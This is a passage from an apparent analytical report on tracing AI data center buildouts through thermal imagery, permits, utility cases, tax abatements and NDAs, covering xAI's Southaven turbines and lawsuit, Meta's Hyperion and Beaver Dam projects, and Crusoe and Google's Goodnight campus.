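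The law center appealed the permit and the department's decisions on the turbines. In December 2025 the local air pollution board heard arguments for seven hours, and several members expressed serious concerns about the department's actions. The board then dismissed the appeal as moot, without deciding whether the 35 turbines should have had permits.

The Federation of American Scientists and the law center disagree about how many of xAI's 35 turbines were unpermitted in the spring of 2025. The Federation counts 20, because it says xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and broke the rules by exceeding that number. The law center counts all 35. Official actions suggest that xAI had no permits for the 15. The county found none in August 2024, and officials later relied on an exemption that permitted turbines wouldn't have needed. The Federation may have mistaken the January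 2025 application for a permit.

### What thermal images add

A running turbine stands out in a thermal image because its exhaust is much hotter than an idle one's. Ordinary photographs are better for identifying the equipment, so the two are most useful together. SouthWings took both kinds of image at Southaven on October 31, 2025. The ordinary photograph shows 18 turbines, and the thermal image shows at least nine of them running. Five of those nine had the circular exhaust stacks of a model called the SMT-130, and four had the rectangular stacks of the larger TM2500.

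Knowing the models makes it possible to calculate the most power these nine turbines should have been producing. The NAACP gives a capacity of 13 MW for an SMT-130 and 22 or 25 MW for a TM2500, depending on the version:

(5 × 13 MW) + (4 × 22 MW) = 153 MW

(5 × 13 MW) + (4 × 25 MW) = 165 MW

The nine turbines' actual output could have been much lower, because a turbine at half power also has hot exhaust. The image doesn't put an upper limit on the whole plant's output, since other turbines may also have been running.

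A single flight also reveals little about which turbines run during the rest of the month. For *'A different set of rules'*, Floodlight reporters flew a thermal drone near the Southaven site in late January 2026 and had several experts examine the footage. They found 27 turbines, 15 of them in operation. But public records that Floodlight obtained showed that xAI had used 18 of the 27 since November, so some of those 18 were presumably idle during the flight. Thermal footage can also lead to overcounting, because a turbine that has just shut down may still look warm.

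Emissions are harder to determine than output because they depend on the turbine's model, pollution controls and hours of operation. Ordinary photographs can reveal some of the controls. Selective catalytic reduction, which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust, requires a large boxy duct and, on the SMT-130, a stack about three stories tall. The NAACP says this equipment was still incomplete on some newly delivered SMT-130s on January 8, 2026. A photograph can't show how well a finished system works or whether the operator has switched it on.

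The difference that controls make is large. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines at Southaven, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The permanent power plant that Mississippi later approved for the same site has a capacity of 1,200 MW and a legal limit of 423.39 tons:

1,700 ÷ 495 = 3.4 tons per MW

423.39 ÷ 1,200 = 0.35 tons per MW

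The first figure is the plaintiffs' estimate of potential emissions, and the second is a limit that the plant may or may not meet. Even so, the tenfold difference means that a turbine count is a poor measure of pollution unless the analyst also knows the type of turbine.

Some satellites measure pollutants directly, but tracing the pollutants to one site is difficult. The Southern Environmental Law Center mentions a study based on NASA data, which Time magazine reported in August 2025. The study found 3% more nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived in Memphis. An increase that small could have other causes, such as traffic or weather.

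A low-flying aircraft or drone is still better for counting running turbines than a thermal satellite such as HotSat-2, although the satellite could in principle repeat the counts without a flight. At HotSat-2's best resolution, 3.5 meters, a turbine unit 100 feet long would be about nine pixels long but only about one pixel wide if it is no wider than an ordinary truck trailer. The image might therefore show that a row of turbines is hot without showing how many are running.

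### A third substation in Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists also used Colossus 1 to test what satellite images can reveal about a campus's grid connection. In July 2024 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a marked-up Google Earth image showing an existing 8 MW substation northeast of the campus and the site of a future 150 MW one to the northwest. A satellite image from October 19, 2025, shows a third substation to the southeast, about as large as the second. The Federation inferred that this one could also deliver around 150 MW.

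The utility had announced in May 2025 that it was building a substation to give xAI another 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW. The inference was correct, but this was a weak test of it because the answer had been public for five months when the satellite took the image. Substations of equal size can also contain different transformers. The 300 MW total falls within Epoch AI's range of 200 to 500 MW, but that range is wide enough to include many other totals.

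Adding up the power sources would have given a worse estimate. In the spring of 2025 the grid supplied 150 MW and the turbines had a capacity of 421.4 MW, for a total of 571 MW, nearly twice the published figure for the campus. Some of the turbines were probably spares or running well below full power.

The same October image shows 12 turbines. The Federation concluded that xAI was keeping to its limit of 15 and had responded to the complaints. That conclusion is reasonable for the number of turbines at Colossus 1, but the image can't show whether xAI met the permit's limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Twelve days later, SouthWings photographed 18 unpermitted turbines less than ten miles away in Southaven, which an analyst looking only at Colossus 1 would have missed.

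### Across the state line

On July 16, 2025, the day the law center appealed the Memphis permit, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven. The site is about a mile from Colossus 2, which is across the border in Tennessee. Krystal Polk, whose family home is across the street, told Floodlight she had no idea xAI was coming until black fences went up.

According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, the first public sign of unpermitted turbines in Southaven came in November 2025, when neighbors complained about noise. xAI had already told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) about its plan for the turbines in an e-mail on July 25.

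The state's correspondence contained more detail than the photographs. Trinity Consultants, which also worked on Project Jupiter, told MDEQ each turbine's model, pollution controls and arrival date. The first three turbines arrived on August 1. The plan grew from 16 turbines in mid-August to 18 by September 10, and on December 11 the consultants announced nine more. The NAACP attached these e-mails to its complaint and used aerial and satellite images to confirm the totals.

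The capacity is still somewhat uncertain, even with the e-mails. The consultants gave 400.5 MW for the first 18 turbines, while the NAACP's figures for each model imply between 354 and 360 MW. The consultants and the NAACP may have used different ratings, since a gas turbine's maximum output varies with the weather.

The later counts come mostly from news reports. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) put the number at 57 in June. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) put it at 59 in July, based on regulators' e-mails. Mississippi Today reported that the number had reached 69 by October.

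| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Seen running | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18, 2025 | 3 | – | Consultants' e-mail |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | At least 9 | Aerial and thermal photographs |
| January 3, 2026 | At least 27 | – | Aerial photographs |
| Late January 2026 | 27 | 15 | Thermal drone footage |
| April 7, 2026 | At least 27 | – | Satellite image |
| June 2026 | 57 | – | News report |
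| July 2026 | 59 | – | Regulators' e-mails |
| October 2026 | 69 | – | News report |

The last three dates are publication dates, so the turbines may have arrived weeks earlier. The Southern Environmental Law Center says xAI added six large turbines in March, but the NAACP still counted "at least" 27 in the satellite image from April. The new turbines may have been outside the area the plaintiffs were counting, or not yet recognizable. Stanciuc's headline describes the turbines as "running", but the article's summary says only that xAI had installed 59. None of the later figures came with a thermal image.

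In January 2026, xAI applied for a state permit to operate 41 turbines at Southaven. MDEQ approved it in March, and the law center has appealed. According to the NAACP, the permit covers a separate, permanent plant with entirely different turbine models, and none of the 27 turbines in the lawsuit, so subtracting 41 from 69 wouldn't give the number of unpermitted turbines.

xAI has now installed some of the permanent plant. TechRadar's *Data center providers are turning to old jet engines* reports that by November the company had installed eight generators made from old jet engines, each with a capacity of up to 50 MW. Gameblog's *Elon Musk fait tourner son centre de données IA* (2026) reports that the New York Times identified them from state permits and satellite images. An analyst counting turbines in a new image will have to identify the model of each one before calling it unpermitted.

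### Trailers, concrete pads and the 12-month limit

On July 29, 2025, four days after xAI's e-mail, MDEQ agreed with the company that the turbines were exempt because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, which made it "mobile", and would be on the site for less than 12 months. The arrangement was also practical because the trailer-mounted turbines could power the campus until the permanent ones were ready.

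In January 2026 the EPA confirmed that even portable turbines need permits. It warned that an exemption could leave them without any emission standards. MDEQ told Floodlight that the new rule left the decision to the states and changed nothing under Mississippi's regulations. It added that general air quality standards still applied to the turbines.

The NAACP's answer relies on a federal definition under which a turbine counts as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while it is working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. The trailers make the turbines easier to deliver, but the turbines stay in one place while they generate power. The plaintiffs describe each turbine as weighing 200,000 pounds and measuring more than 100 feet, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

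The NAACP also points to photographs showing concrete pads under all 27 turbines, at least ten transformers between the rows, and two white buildings that it believes house electrical switches. It argues that a company planning a short stay could have used gravel or timber mats, which are cheaper. This is fairly good evidence that xAI expected to generate power at the site for a long time. It is weaker evidence that xAI expected to keep any particular turbine there, because it could have planned to replace the machines and reuse the pads.

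The 12-month limit may be a bigger problem for the state's position. The first three turbines reached it on August 1, 2026. Mississippi Today reported in October that MDEQ had allowed some units to run for five more months because the permanent turbines were late. The consultants' list of arrival dates can be used to work out when each of the first 18 turbines should have left. Images are less useful because they can't show whether xAI has replaced a turbine with another of the same model.

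### The Justice Department's national security argument

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens sue polluters. On May 6 it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would shut down the turbines while the case continues. In June, xAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the turbines were mobile, that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue and that such citizen suits are unconstitutional.

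The U.S. Department of Justice sided with xAI in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security because the military relies on Grok, xAI's AI model. It cited a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who described Grok as one of only three AI models suitable for critical missions on secret and top-secret networks. In one operation, a targeting system that used Grok helped American forces send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

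This argument was about losing electricity, not the danger that published images might help an attacker. The government's brief doesn't show how much of Colossus 2 the military needs, or whether xAI could serve it from other sites. Stanley warned that limited energy or reserve computing capacity would severely affect military tools, which is plausible if the military's work shares computers with xAI's other customers. But outsiders can't tell from the power plant's size how much of it supports the Pentagon.

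The department didn't think the court should examine those reasons. It mainly argued that the executive branch decides how to enforce federal law, so it can end a citizen suit it opposes. The penalties in such a suit go to the Treasury, which the department considered another reason for government control. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, supported the motion, warning of immediate harm to the state's economy. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*, report that the EPA's administrator backed the motion too, six months after his agency had said such turbines need permits. The two positions are compatible, because a government can believe a rule applies and still choose not to enforce it.

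### The October 2026 rulings

Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's motion on October 19. She allowed the government to join the case but found no reasonable reading of the Clean Air Act that would let it end the suit on its own. Mississippi Today quotes her conclusion that Congress wanted individuals to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the law. According to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, she considered the national security concerns irrelevant to the question before her, and she did not weigh Grok's military value against the pollution.

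On October 30 the judge rejected xAI's own motion in a 28-page opinion. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) quotes her holding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air quality plan. She also found that the plaintiffs could sue and that citizen suits are constitutional.

The ruling on mobile sources removes xAI's main defense but isn't a final judgment against the company. At this stage the court summarized the plaintiffs' turbine counts and emission estimates as allegations and made no findings about them, though these figures may still matter for the remedy. The NAACP's later estimate for the whole site is more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about three times its estimate for the original 27 turbines.

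The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $57 million for one violation lasting from August 1, 2025, to October 30, 2026. That is less than 0.3% of the $20 billion investment xAI has announced in Southaven, so an order to switch off the turbines would matter much more than the penalty.

The court scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24, 2026, but had not ruled by October 30. Earthjustice, which also represents the NAACP, lists the two October rulings as the latest updates on its page *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company said in August it would replace the unpermitted turbines with the permitted plant, which could take at least a year. The turbines may be gone before the court rules on the injunction,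 as turbines in Memphis were when the board there dismissed the earlier appeal. The NAACP could still seek penalties for the time the unpermitted turbines ran.

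## Richland Parish and Armstrong County: reading utility cases and tax agreements

The photographs of Southaven could only show turbines that had already arrived. Utility cases and tax agreements can reveal what a developer intends to build years later, because a utility has to plan its power plants well ahead and a county usually wants to know what it is exempting from tax. They may also state how long a contract lasts and who pays if a campus closes early. Epoch AI considers permitting documents one of the most reliable sources on future plans, but warns that a campus may still shrink, expand or fall behind schedule.

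### Three gas plants for Meta

Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, needs more electricity than the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, could spare. In October 2024, Entergy asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three new gas plants totaling 2,262 MW and costing about $3.2 billion. A regulated utility needs this approval because it normally recovers the cost of a plant from its customers. Entergy filed the case, docket U-37425, more than a month before Meta announced the campus, so anyone following the commission's dockets could already see that a very large project was coming to northern Louisiana.

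The plants' capacity gives a rough estimate of the campus's demand. If all 2,262 MW went to Hyperion, a peak PUE of 1.2 would leave about 1,890 MW for computing. The true figure could be lower, because the plants feed Entergy's whole system and a utility needs reserves, or higher, if older plants supply part of the campus. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Hyperion could grow to 5 GW, more than twice the capacity of the three plants. A utility case may therefore cover only the first part of a developer's plan.

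The main dispute was over who would pay for the gas plants. Meta's contract with Entergy lasts 15 years, while a gas plant can easily run for 30. If Entergy spread the plants' $3.2 billion cost evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion would remain when the contract ended, not counting interest and profit. Entergy argued that Meta's payments would cover the plants' costs during the contract. Opponents, including the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, warned that households could have to pay the rest if Meta left. Other customers would also help pay for a new transmission line costing about $550 million. Much of the contract was confidential, so the public couldn't check how well it protected them. The commission approved the plants in August 2025 by four votes to one.

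### Requests to connect to the grid

Most American grid operators publish their queues of proposed power plants, usually with each project's fuel, capacity, county and planned opening date. Large electricity users' requests to connect are more often confidential or anonymous. An outsider may therefore find a gas plant or battery meant for a campus but not the campus's own request. A plant that will never connect to the grid may not be in the queue either.

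Published totals of the power that large users have requested are poor forecasts of what will be built. The 466,497 MW that data centers had requested from ERCOT by June 2026 is about eight times the 58 GW that Cleanview counted under construction nationwide that November. Some developers apply before they have land, financing or a customer, because a place in line is valuable and costs little compared with a campus. Others apply in several places and build wherever they can get power first. A developer who wants one 500 MW campus and asks three utilities for power adds 1,500 MW to the total, but at least 1,000 MW of that will never be built. If the requests are anonymous, nobody outside the utilities can remove the duplicates.

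A proposal in Nebraska shows how uncertain a single project can be. Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* (2026) describes documents that the Flatwater Free Press, a local news outlet, obtained from a private meeting of a public power district. They outline a Google data center that would need 1,000 to 3,000 MW, with a gas plant that the energy developer Tenaska would build. Google told Cleanview that it had no contract for the plant, and the pipeline company named as a possible gas supplier denied any such partnership. Tenaska had taken options on about 2,600 acres in four counties under two company names, so a researcher who had only the deeds could easily have counted several projects.

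### Crusoe's tax agreement in Armstrong County

Crusoe, the builder of the Abilene campus, is developing the Goodnight campus near Claude, Texas. It submitted its first tax abatement documents to Armstrong County in August 2024, nine months before construction began and 15 months before Google announced a campus in the county. The documents were therefore the best early evidence of the project's size.

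The table compares later evidence with the original terms, which come from New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* and Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (2026).

| Subject | Original tax documents | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Four in phase 1, three in phase 2 | Six, four of them much larger than the first two |
| Power | 530 MW, then 500 MW | 525 MW approved from the grid, 933 MW of gas proposed |
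| Investment | $29 billion | $38.1 billion, as Epoch AI estimates it |
| Deadline | End of 2027 | October 2027, as Epoch AI projects it |
| Energy sources | Mainly wind and solar | Grid power, wind, gas and batteries |

The power clause has more detail than a press release would. According to The Energy Mag's *Crusoe Plans $1B Texas AI Data Center Expansion, Pursues Nuclear Power* (2026), the agreement allows up to 530 MW for the first four buildings and plans four data halls of 25 MW in each:

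4 buildings × 4 halls × 25 MW = 400 MW

530 MW ÷ 400 MW = 1.33

The halls' 400 MW is probably IT power and the 530 MW facility power, since the ratio between them, about 1.33, is a normal peak PUE. The investment clause supports this reading. Dividing $29 billion by the campus's total of 1,030 MW gives about $28 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the $30 billion that Epoch AI considers typical for a gigawatt of facility power and well below the $38 billion for a gigawatt of IT power.

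Epoch AI now projects 1,006 MW of IT power for Goodnight, which probably doesn't confirm the 1,030 MW in the tax documents. At a peak PUE of 1.33, the original plan's 1,030 MW included only about 775 MW of IT power. Crusoe seems to have increased the planned IT power by roughly 30% while reducing the number of buildings from seven to six.

The list of equipment that qualifies for an abatement can also show a campus's planned power sources. In November 2025, soon after Google's announcement, New Project Media reported that amended filings had added gas turbines and batteries to the project. Crusoe didn't apply for the turbines' air permit until January 30, 2026, so the gas plant appeared in the tax file about two months before the permit application.

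However, not every mention of power equipment is a clue. A 2026 agreement for a Crusoe data center in Haskell County, Texas, covers servers, racks, backup generators and any equipment that generates, stores or transmits electricity. Lawyers may write a definition that broad to keep the developer's options open. The change at Goodnight was better evidence because Crusoe had gone back to the county to add specific equipment.

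Researchers also need every version of an agreement. New Project Media found that the amended filings left out some details of the plans, and suspected that Crusoe was redrawing the campus. Epoch AI links to an amended agreement that has updated blueprints on page 46. The two organizations may have read different amendments, or different parts of the same long one.

### Matching the power to the buildings

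The air permit application describes a gas plant of 20 turbines with a combined capacity of 933 MW. Buildings 1 to 4 would use grid power, with diesel generators as backup. Buildings 5 and 6 would have no grid connection and depend entirely on the gas plant, which would also back up Building 4 "to reduce the load on the utility grid".

The request for grid power is public in this case. Crusoe wanted to pair the campus with an existing wind farm next door, and a 2025 Texas law requires the state's utility commission to approve such arrangements. Trinetti (2026) reports in *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* that the commission approved two loads, of 265 MW and 260 MW. ERCOT bills the campus for the difference between its power use and the wind farm's output. Satellite images could not show that ERCOT can also order either load to shut down within 30 minutes to protect the grid.

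ERCOT's power to disconnect the Goodnight campus is strong evidence that it is on ERCOT's grid. Cleanview puts the campus in the Southwest Power Pool, a neighboring grid that includes much of the Panhandle, so an outsider relying on Cleanview could have searched for these records in the wrong place.

We can use these figures to check whether the planned supply fits the buildings. Epoch AI estimates 103 MW of IT power for each of the first two buildings, which leaves 800 MW for the other four, or 200 MW each. The table assumes a peak PUE of 1.2, Epoch AI's usual figure for Google.

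| Buildings | IT power | Facility power | Main supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 206 MW | 247 MW | 265 MW grid load |
| 3 and 4 | 400 MW | 480 MW | 260 MW grid load |
| 5 and 6 | 400 MW | 480 MW | 933 MW gas plant |

The first grid load is enough for two buildings, but the second is 220 MW short. The gas plant would have to supply 700 MW to make up the difference. The remaining 233 MW equals the capacity of five of the 20 turbines, a plausible reserve for a plant without a grid connection. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the reserve would shrink to about one turbine. The gas plant therefore looks necessary for the full campus, and the larger buildings could not all run at full power on the grid supply approved so far.

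The application also lists 173 diesel backup generators totaling 519 MW, almost the same as the 525 MW of approved grid load. Crusoe apparently sized them to replace only the grid supply, so the method used earlier for Amazon's permit in Virginia, which treats backup capacity as facility power, would give less than half of Goodnight's planned size.

Adding up every power source would overstate the campus's regular power supply. Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus* lists 933 MW of gas, 265 MW of wind, 519 MW of diesel and about 1 GW of batteries. These total about 2.7 GW, but the diesel generators are for emergencies and batteries only store electricity.

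The gas plant could emit up to 4.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. If all 20 turbines ran at full power all year, that would be about 0.55 tons per megawatt-hour, which is reasonable for turbines of this type, so the figure appears to include the reserve turbines. Actual emissions would be lower if Crusoe switched some turbines off when the campus needed less power, as described in the application.

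### Google's role

Google announced its campus in Armstrong County in November 2025, and later confirmed to Cleanview that it was working with Crusoe on Goodnight. The first clue to the tenant, the building designs in the August 2024 tax documents, was misleading. Crusoe had reused its own design from Stargate, so an analyst comparing blueprints could reasonably have guessed that Goodnight was for OpenAI.

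Google said it had not signed a contract to buy power from the gas plant, and a person familiar with the negotiations said the amount Google would use was still undecided. In April 2026 it was therefore accurate to call Goodnight a Google campus with a proposed gas plant, but premature to say that Google had bought 933 MW of gas power.

The project's ownership is less clear. New Project Media reported that Crusoe had agreed to sell the project to Google. Trinetti describes a synthetic lease led by Bank of America, an arrangement in which a financing entity typically holds the property while the tenant controls it. State building records still list a Crusoe affiliate, GN DC1 LLC, as the owner. A deed search might therefore not show Google's name.

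In July 2026 Epoch AI still marked Google as a "speculative" owner and user. The label was cautious, given Google's confirmation, though controlling a site is different from owning the chips inside it. In November, Crusoe said it was developing a Google campus in Armstrong, according to CNA's *Google acquires Wyoming data center site from AI infrastructure firm Crusoe*.

None of these records establishes which chips Goodnight will have. Epoch AI lists two generations of Nvidia chips and projects about 2.0 million H100-equivalents. If Google instead used its own TPUs, with the same performance per megawatt as its newest Omaha building, the total would be about 1.4 million.

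### When the buildings will open

Goodnight's building registrations use another name, Project Llano, so a search for "Goodnight" or "Google" could miss them. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation has two records for Building 1, registered eight days apart. One covers the shell, with 484,954 square feet and a cost of $292 million. The other covers the interior, with 484,965 square feet, four data halls and a cost of $500 million. The two costs can be added, for a total of $792 million, but adding the floor areas would count the same space twice.

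The four data halls match the tax agreement. At 25 MW each, they provide 100 MW of IT power, very close to Epoch AI's estimate of 103 MW. Buildings 3 to 6 have about 805,000 square feet each, 1.66 times the floor area of the building with the four halls. If power rose in proportion to floor area, each would have about 170 MW, less than the 200 MW Epoch AI estimates. Reaching 200 MW would require more computing per square foot or a more efficient layout.

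The registered dates are less reliable. Work on Buildings 3 and 4 was registered to start in May and June 2026, but Epoch AI could already see foundations for both in an image from December 2025. The registrations may refer to a later stage of construction. The Energy Mag reported that Building 3 was due for completion on August 1, ten weeks after its registered start. No one could put up a building of that size in ten weeks, so either the crews had started earlier or the date was wrong.

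The interior registration for Building 1 gives a completion date of September 12, 2026. Epoch AI doubted this date because crews had begun installing the cooling equipment only in April. A similar building at Abilene had taken about eight months to go from that stage to operation, so Epoch AI projected that Building 1 would begin operating on December 15. It added two months for Building 2 because its registered completion date was about two months after Building 1's. This is sensible because the gap between the registered dates may be right even if both dates are too early.

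Cleanview described the first two buildings as already constructed in satellite images from February 24, almost two months before Epoch AI saw the cooling equipment being installed. Cleanview's description could have made the site seem further along, but both accounts can be right if "constructed" refers to the shells. Cleanview also saw no gas turbines at the site.

Regulators could cause further delays. Baxtel's *Crusoe*, an entry in a trade directory, reports that in August 2026 ERCOT stopped approving the connection of new data centers of 75 MW or more, pending a state audit due in December. It also reports that Texas paused permits for data center projects in September, including the air permit for Goodnight's gas plant. If this is correct, Building 1 could be finished but still have to wait for electricity. The directory's dates need checking, however, because it says Building 4 was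 started in June 2026, and the building's foundations had already been visible for six months by then.

### How much the public learns about tax breaks

Armstrong County's documents are unusually informative. Other local governments disclose anything from a full set of projections to little more than a company's name.

Callaway County, Missouri, approved a tax break for another Crusoe campus in December 2026. KBIA's *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (2026) names the company and reports a 212-acre site, two buildings of about 350,000 square feet each and a 25-year term for the tax break. The tax break covers part of the tax on movable property, including servers, but not the tax on land and buildings.

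A Crusoe official said the agreement would bring in almost $100 million over 25 years, or about $4 million a year. The county's lawyer cited projections of $227 million for firefighting agencies and nearly $500 million for schools. The larger figures may include taxes that the county isn't reducing. None of these figures is the amount Crusoe will save, which residents would need to know to judge the deal. An opposition group, Preserve Callaway County, has asked Crusoe for more transparency.

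The Elgin Courier's *Subsidies entice $4B data center* reports that commissioners in Bastrop County, Texas, unanimously approved a tax agreement with the data center operator EdgeConneX while its details remained private, so residents knew which company was involved but not what it would receive. Texas also requires a county to publish the applicant's name at least 30 days before it votes on an abatement. A notice from Guadalupe County satisfies that rule by naming only Palomino Alpha, LLC, without telling residents who is behind the company.

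State tax breaks are often harder to trace than local ones because a city or county usually signs an agreement with a particular company, while a state may exempt every data center that meets certain conditions. *How to Rein in Big Tech's Secret Data Center Deals* (Garofalo, 2025) found incentives in 32 states, fewer than the 38 sales tax exemptions in the more recent Associated Press guide. Neither count shows how many of those states publish each company's savings, which Texas keeps secret.

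Statewide totals can at least show when a program costs more than predicted. In February 2023 the Texas comptroller predicted that data center tax breaks would cost $130 million in 2025, but they cost $1 billion. Garofalo, writing for a group that campaigns against corporate power, argues that the subsidies aren't worth their cost. He says no state limits the total cost of its program or the amount one company can claim. The Texas overrun is a problem for supporters of the subsidies too, because legislators can't weigh costs against benefits when the estimate is off by a factor of seven.

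Subsidy Tracker, a database kept by the research group Good Jobs First, lists the best-known deals by company. It includes up to $8 billion in incentives for Amazon's complex in Indiana and $687.6 million for a Meta data center in El Paso, Texas. The database is useful for finding agreements, but a company's total may be low because its deals were secret rather than small.

### What a landlord tells investors

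Public companies have to disclose important contracts to investors, and a lease for a whole campus usually qualifies. One example is Galaxy Digital, which owns the Helios campus in Dickens County, Texas. The Texas Spur's *$20.5M tax abatement paves way for Galaxy growth in Dickens County* reports on an agreement that gives the campus 200 MW of gross capacity and names the cloud company CoreWeave as Galaxy's partner.

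Galaxy's investor disclosures show that the first phase provides CoreWeave with 133 MW of IT power under a 15-year lease. The 200 MW in the tax agreement is 1.5 times that figure, so an analyst who had only the agreement and assumed a peak PUE of 1.4 would have estimated 143 MW, about 7% too high. CoreWeave later committed to the rest of the site's approved 800 MW, bringing its total IT power to 526 MW. Galaxy expects the leases to generate an average of more than $1 billion in revenue a year.

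Investors thus learned the tenant, the IT power, the length of the lease and the approximate rent. Crusoe is privately held and doesn't have to publish this information about Goodnight. Google's parent, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but it is so large that it may not have to disclose a lease worth billions of dollars separately.

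## Beaver Dam and Tucson: secrecy agreements between developers and local governments

Residents near a planned campus often don't learn who will use it for a long time, because a developer may negotiate for a year or more before filing anything that a search would find. Local officials hear about the project first because the developer has to ask them about land, water and taxes. Many developers want a signed NDA before that conversation starts.

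### How officials keep a project quiet

Employees, rather than politicians, often sign these agreements. In Pima County, Arizona, which surrounds Tucson, the elected supervisors had delegated signing to the procurement director. Supervisor Matt Heinz told AZ Luminaria (2025), a local news site, that he hadn't known about the NDA that supposedly applied to him. Some agreements also withhold the company's identity from the government that signs them. The *Nondisclosure Agreement* (2019) from Fort Bend County, Texas, refers to "a company" and lets it reveal its identity later. The form doesn't state the company's industry.

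Code names and shell companies make public agendas uninformative. Minnesota Reformer's *Want an AI data center in your city?* reports that a campus in Hermantown, Minnesota, appeared in planning documents as "Project Loon". A campus in Rosemount, also in Minnesota, was called "Project Bigfoot", and a state senator recalled that an employee of the tech company came to public meetings as "Ken Confidential".

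Open-meetings laws generally apply when a quorum, usually a majority of a public body's members, meets. Officials can avoid a quorum by arranging briefings for one or two members at a time. The Frontier, an Oklahoma news outlet, obtained e-mails showing this practice in Claremore, where the developer Beale Infrastructure was planning a data center. The city's economic development director, who had signed an NDA, offered to contact a single county commissioner "to avoid quorum prompting a meeting notice". The city manager advised Beale to talk privately to members of a tax district before their first public meeting, because a hearing on another project had just drawn more than three hours of protest.

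Claremore says it followed all open-meetings and records laws. In May 2025 its council approved both an agreement with a shell company tied to Beale and a contract to power the site. Nothing on the agenda indicated that a data center was planned, and residents first heard of the plan in December.

Lawyers writing for NAIOP, a trade association for commercial property developers, also suggest that a company show officials a document in person or on a video call without leaving a copy. This is a bigger obstacle for researchers than an NDA, because a public records request covers only documents that the government holds. The same lawyers point out that the NDA itself is usually a public record.

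### The main clauses

Pima County signed a nondisclosure agreement in 2023 for Project Blue, a data center campus planned near Tucson. AZ Luminaria (2025) obtained the agreement through a records request, and the Arizona Daily Star published more of its wording. The agreement names Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, as the other party.

| Subject | What the county agreed to |
|---|---|
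| Secret information | Anything nonpublic about the company, including the existence of the talks |
| Duration | Five years, or until the project is complete if that is sooner |
| County staff | They don't learn the user's name unless the law requires it |
| Records requests | The county may release what the law requires, but gives Amazon 10 days' notice |

The notice gives Amazon time to ask a court to block the release, so the clause can delay an answer. It doesn't let the county ignore the records law. A second agreement, from June 2024, was with IPI Management LLC, a Delaware company representing other backers. It covers formulae, machinery, source codes and much else, and reads like a standard contract between two businesses.

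A prosecutor in Wagoner County, Oklahoma, made the same criticism of a form that Beale used there. He objected to keeping "the existence of any discussions" secret and to settling disputes in Delaware, and later advised that such agreements were probably unenforceable under the state's transparency laws. No county official signed after that. D.A. Jeremy Telman, a contract law professor who reviewed several Oklahoma NDAs for The Frontier, also doubted that they were enforceable. But an unenforceable NDA can still keep officials quiet if they think it is binding or fear that the developer will leave.

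### Beaver Dam

Meta is building a data center that will cost over $1 billion in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* describes how the project was kept secret. On December 1, 2023, the nonprofit that handles the city's economic development signed a nondisclosure agreement with Balloonist LLC, a company nobody in town had heard of. The agreement did not mention Meta or a data center, and it barred the nonprofit from revealing that the project existed.

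In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for a preliminary agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC. In November it created a tax district, which uses the new property taxes from a development to help pay for it. The agendas and minutes of both meetings don't mention a data center, but a November agreement does. Anyone who obtained and read it could have learned what the project was three months before the city's partners announced it.

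That announcement came in February 2025, 14 months after the NDA, and described a "potential data center project" by an unnamed company. In April, Bloomberg reported that the company was Meta. Wisconsin Watch dates Meta's confirmation to December, but Wisconsin Public Radio's *Meta to Invest $1 Billion on Beaver Dam Data Center* (2025) describes a press conference and groundbreaking ceremony on November 12, and Bloomberg's *Meta Pledges $1 Billion to Build AI Data Center in Wisconsin* (2025) has the same date.

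By then crews were working on the site. The state had agreed to exempt the project from sales tax, and the city had agreed to issue up to $110 million in developer-funded bonds, most of it for private project costs, if Meta met certain conditions. Meta still declined to say how much electricity the campus would use.

Trent Campbell, who leads the development nonprofit, said that for months after the NDA nobody knew whether the project would happen. That is a good reason for silence in early 2024, but a much weaker one for November, when the council was setting up a tax district for the data center.

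The shell company's name helped researchers link Meta to other projects. Balloonist had also signed an NDA with Menomonie, in northwestern Wisconsin, so Meta's confirmation that it was involved in one city suggested it was involved in the other. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* also linked Meta to DB Stu LLC, the company behind a proposal in Mount Orab, Ohio, partly because DB Stu was incorporated on the same day as Balloonist. The shared date would be weak evidence alone, but Hunterbrook had other clues.

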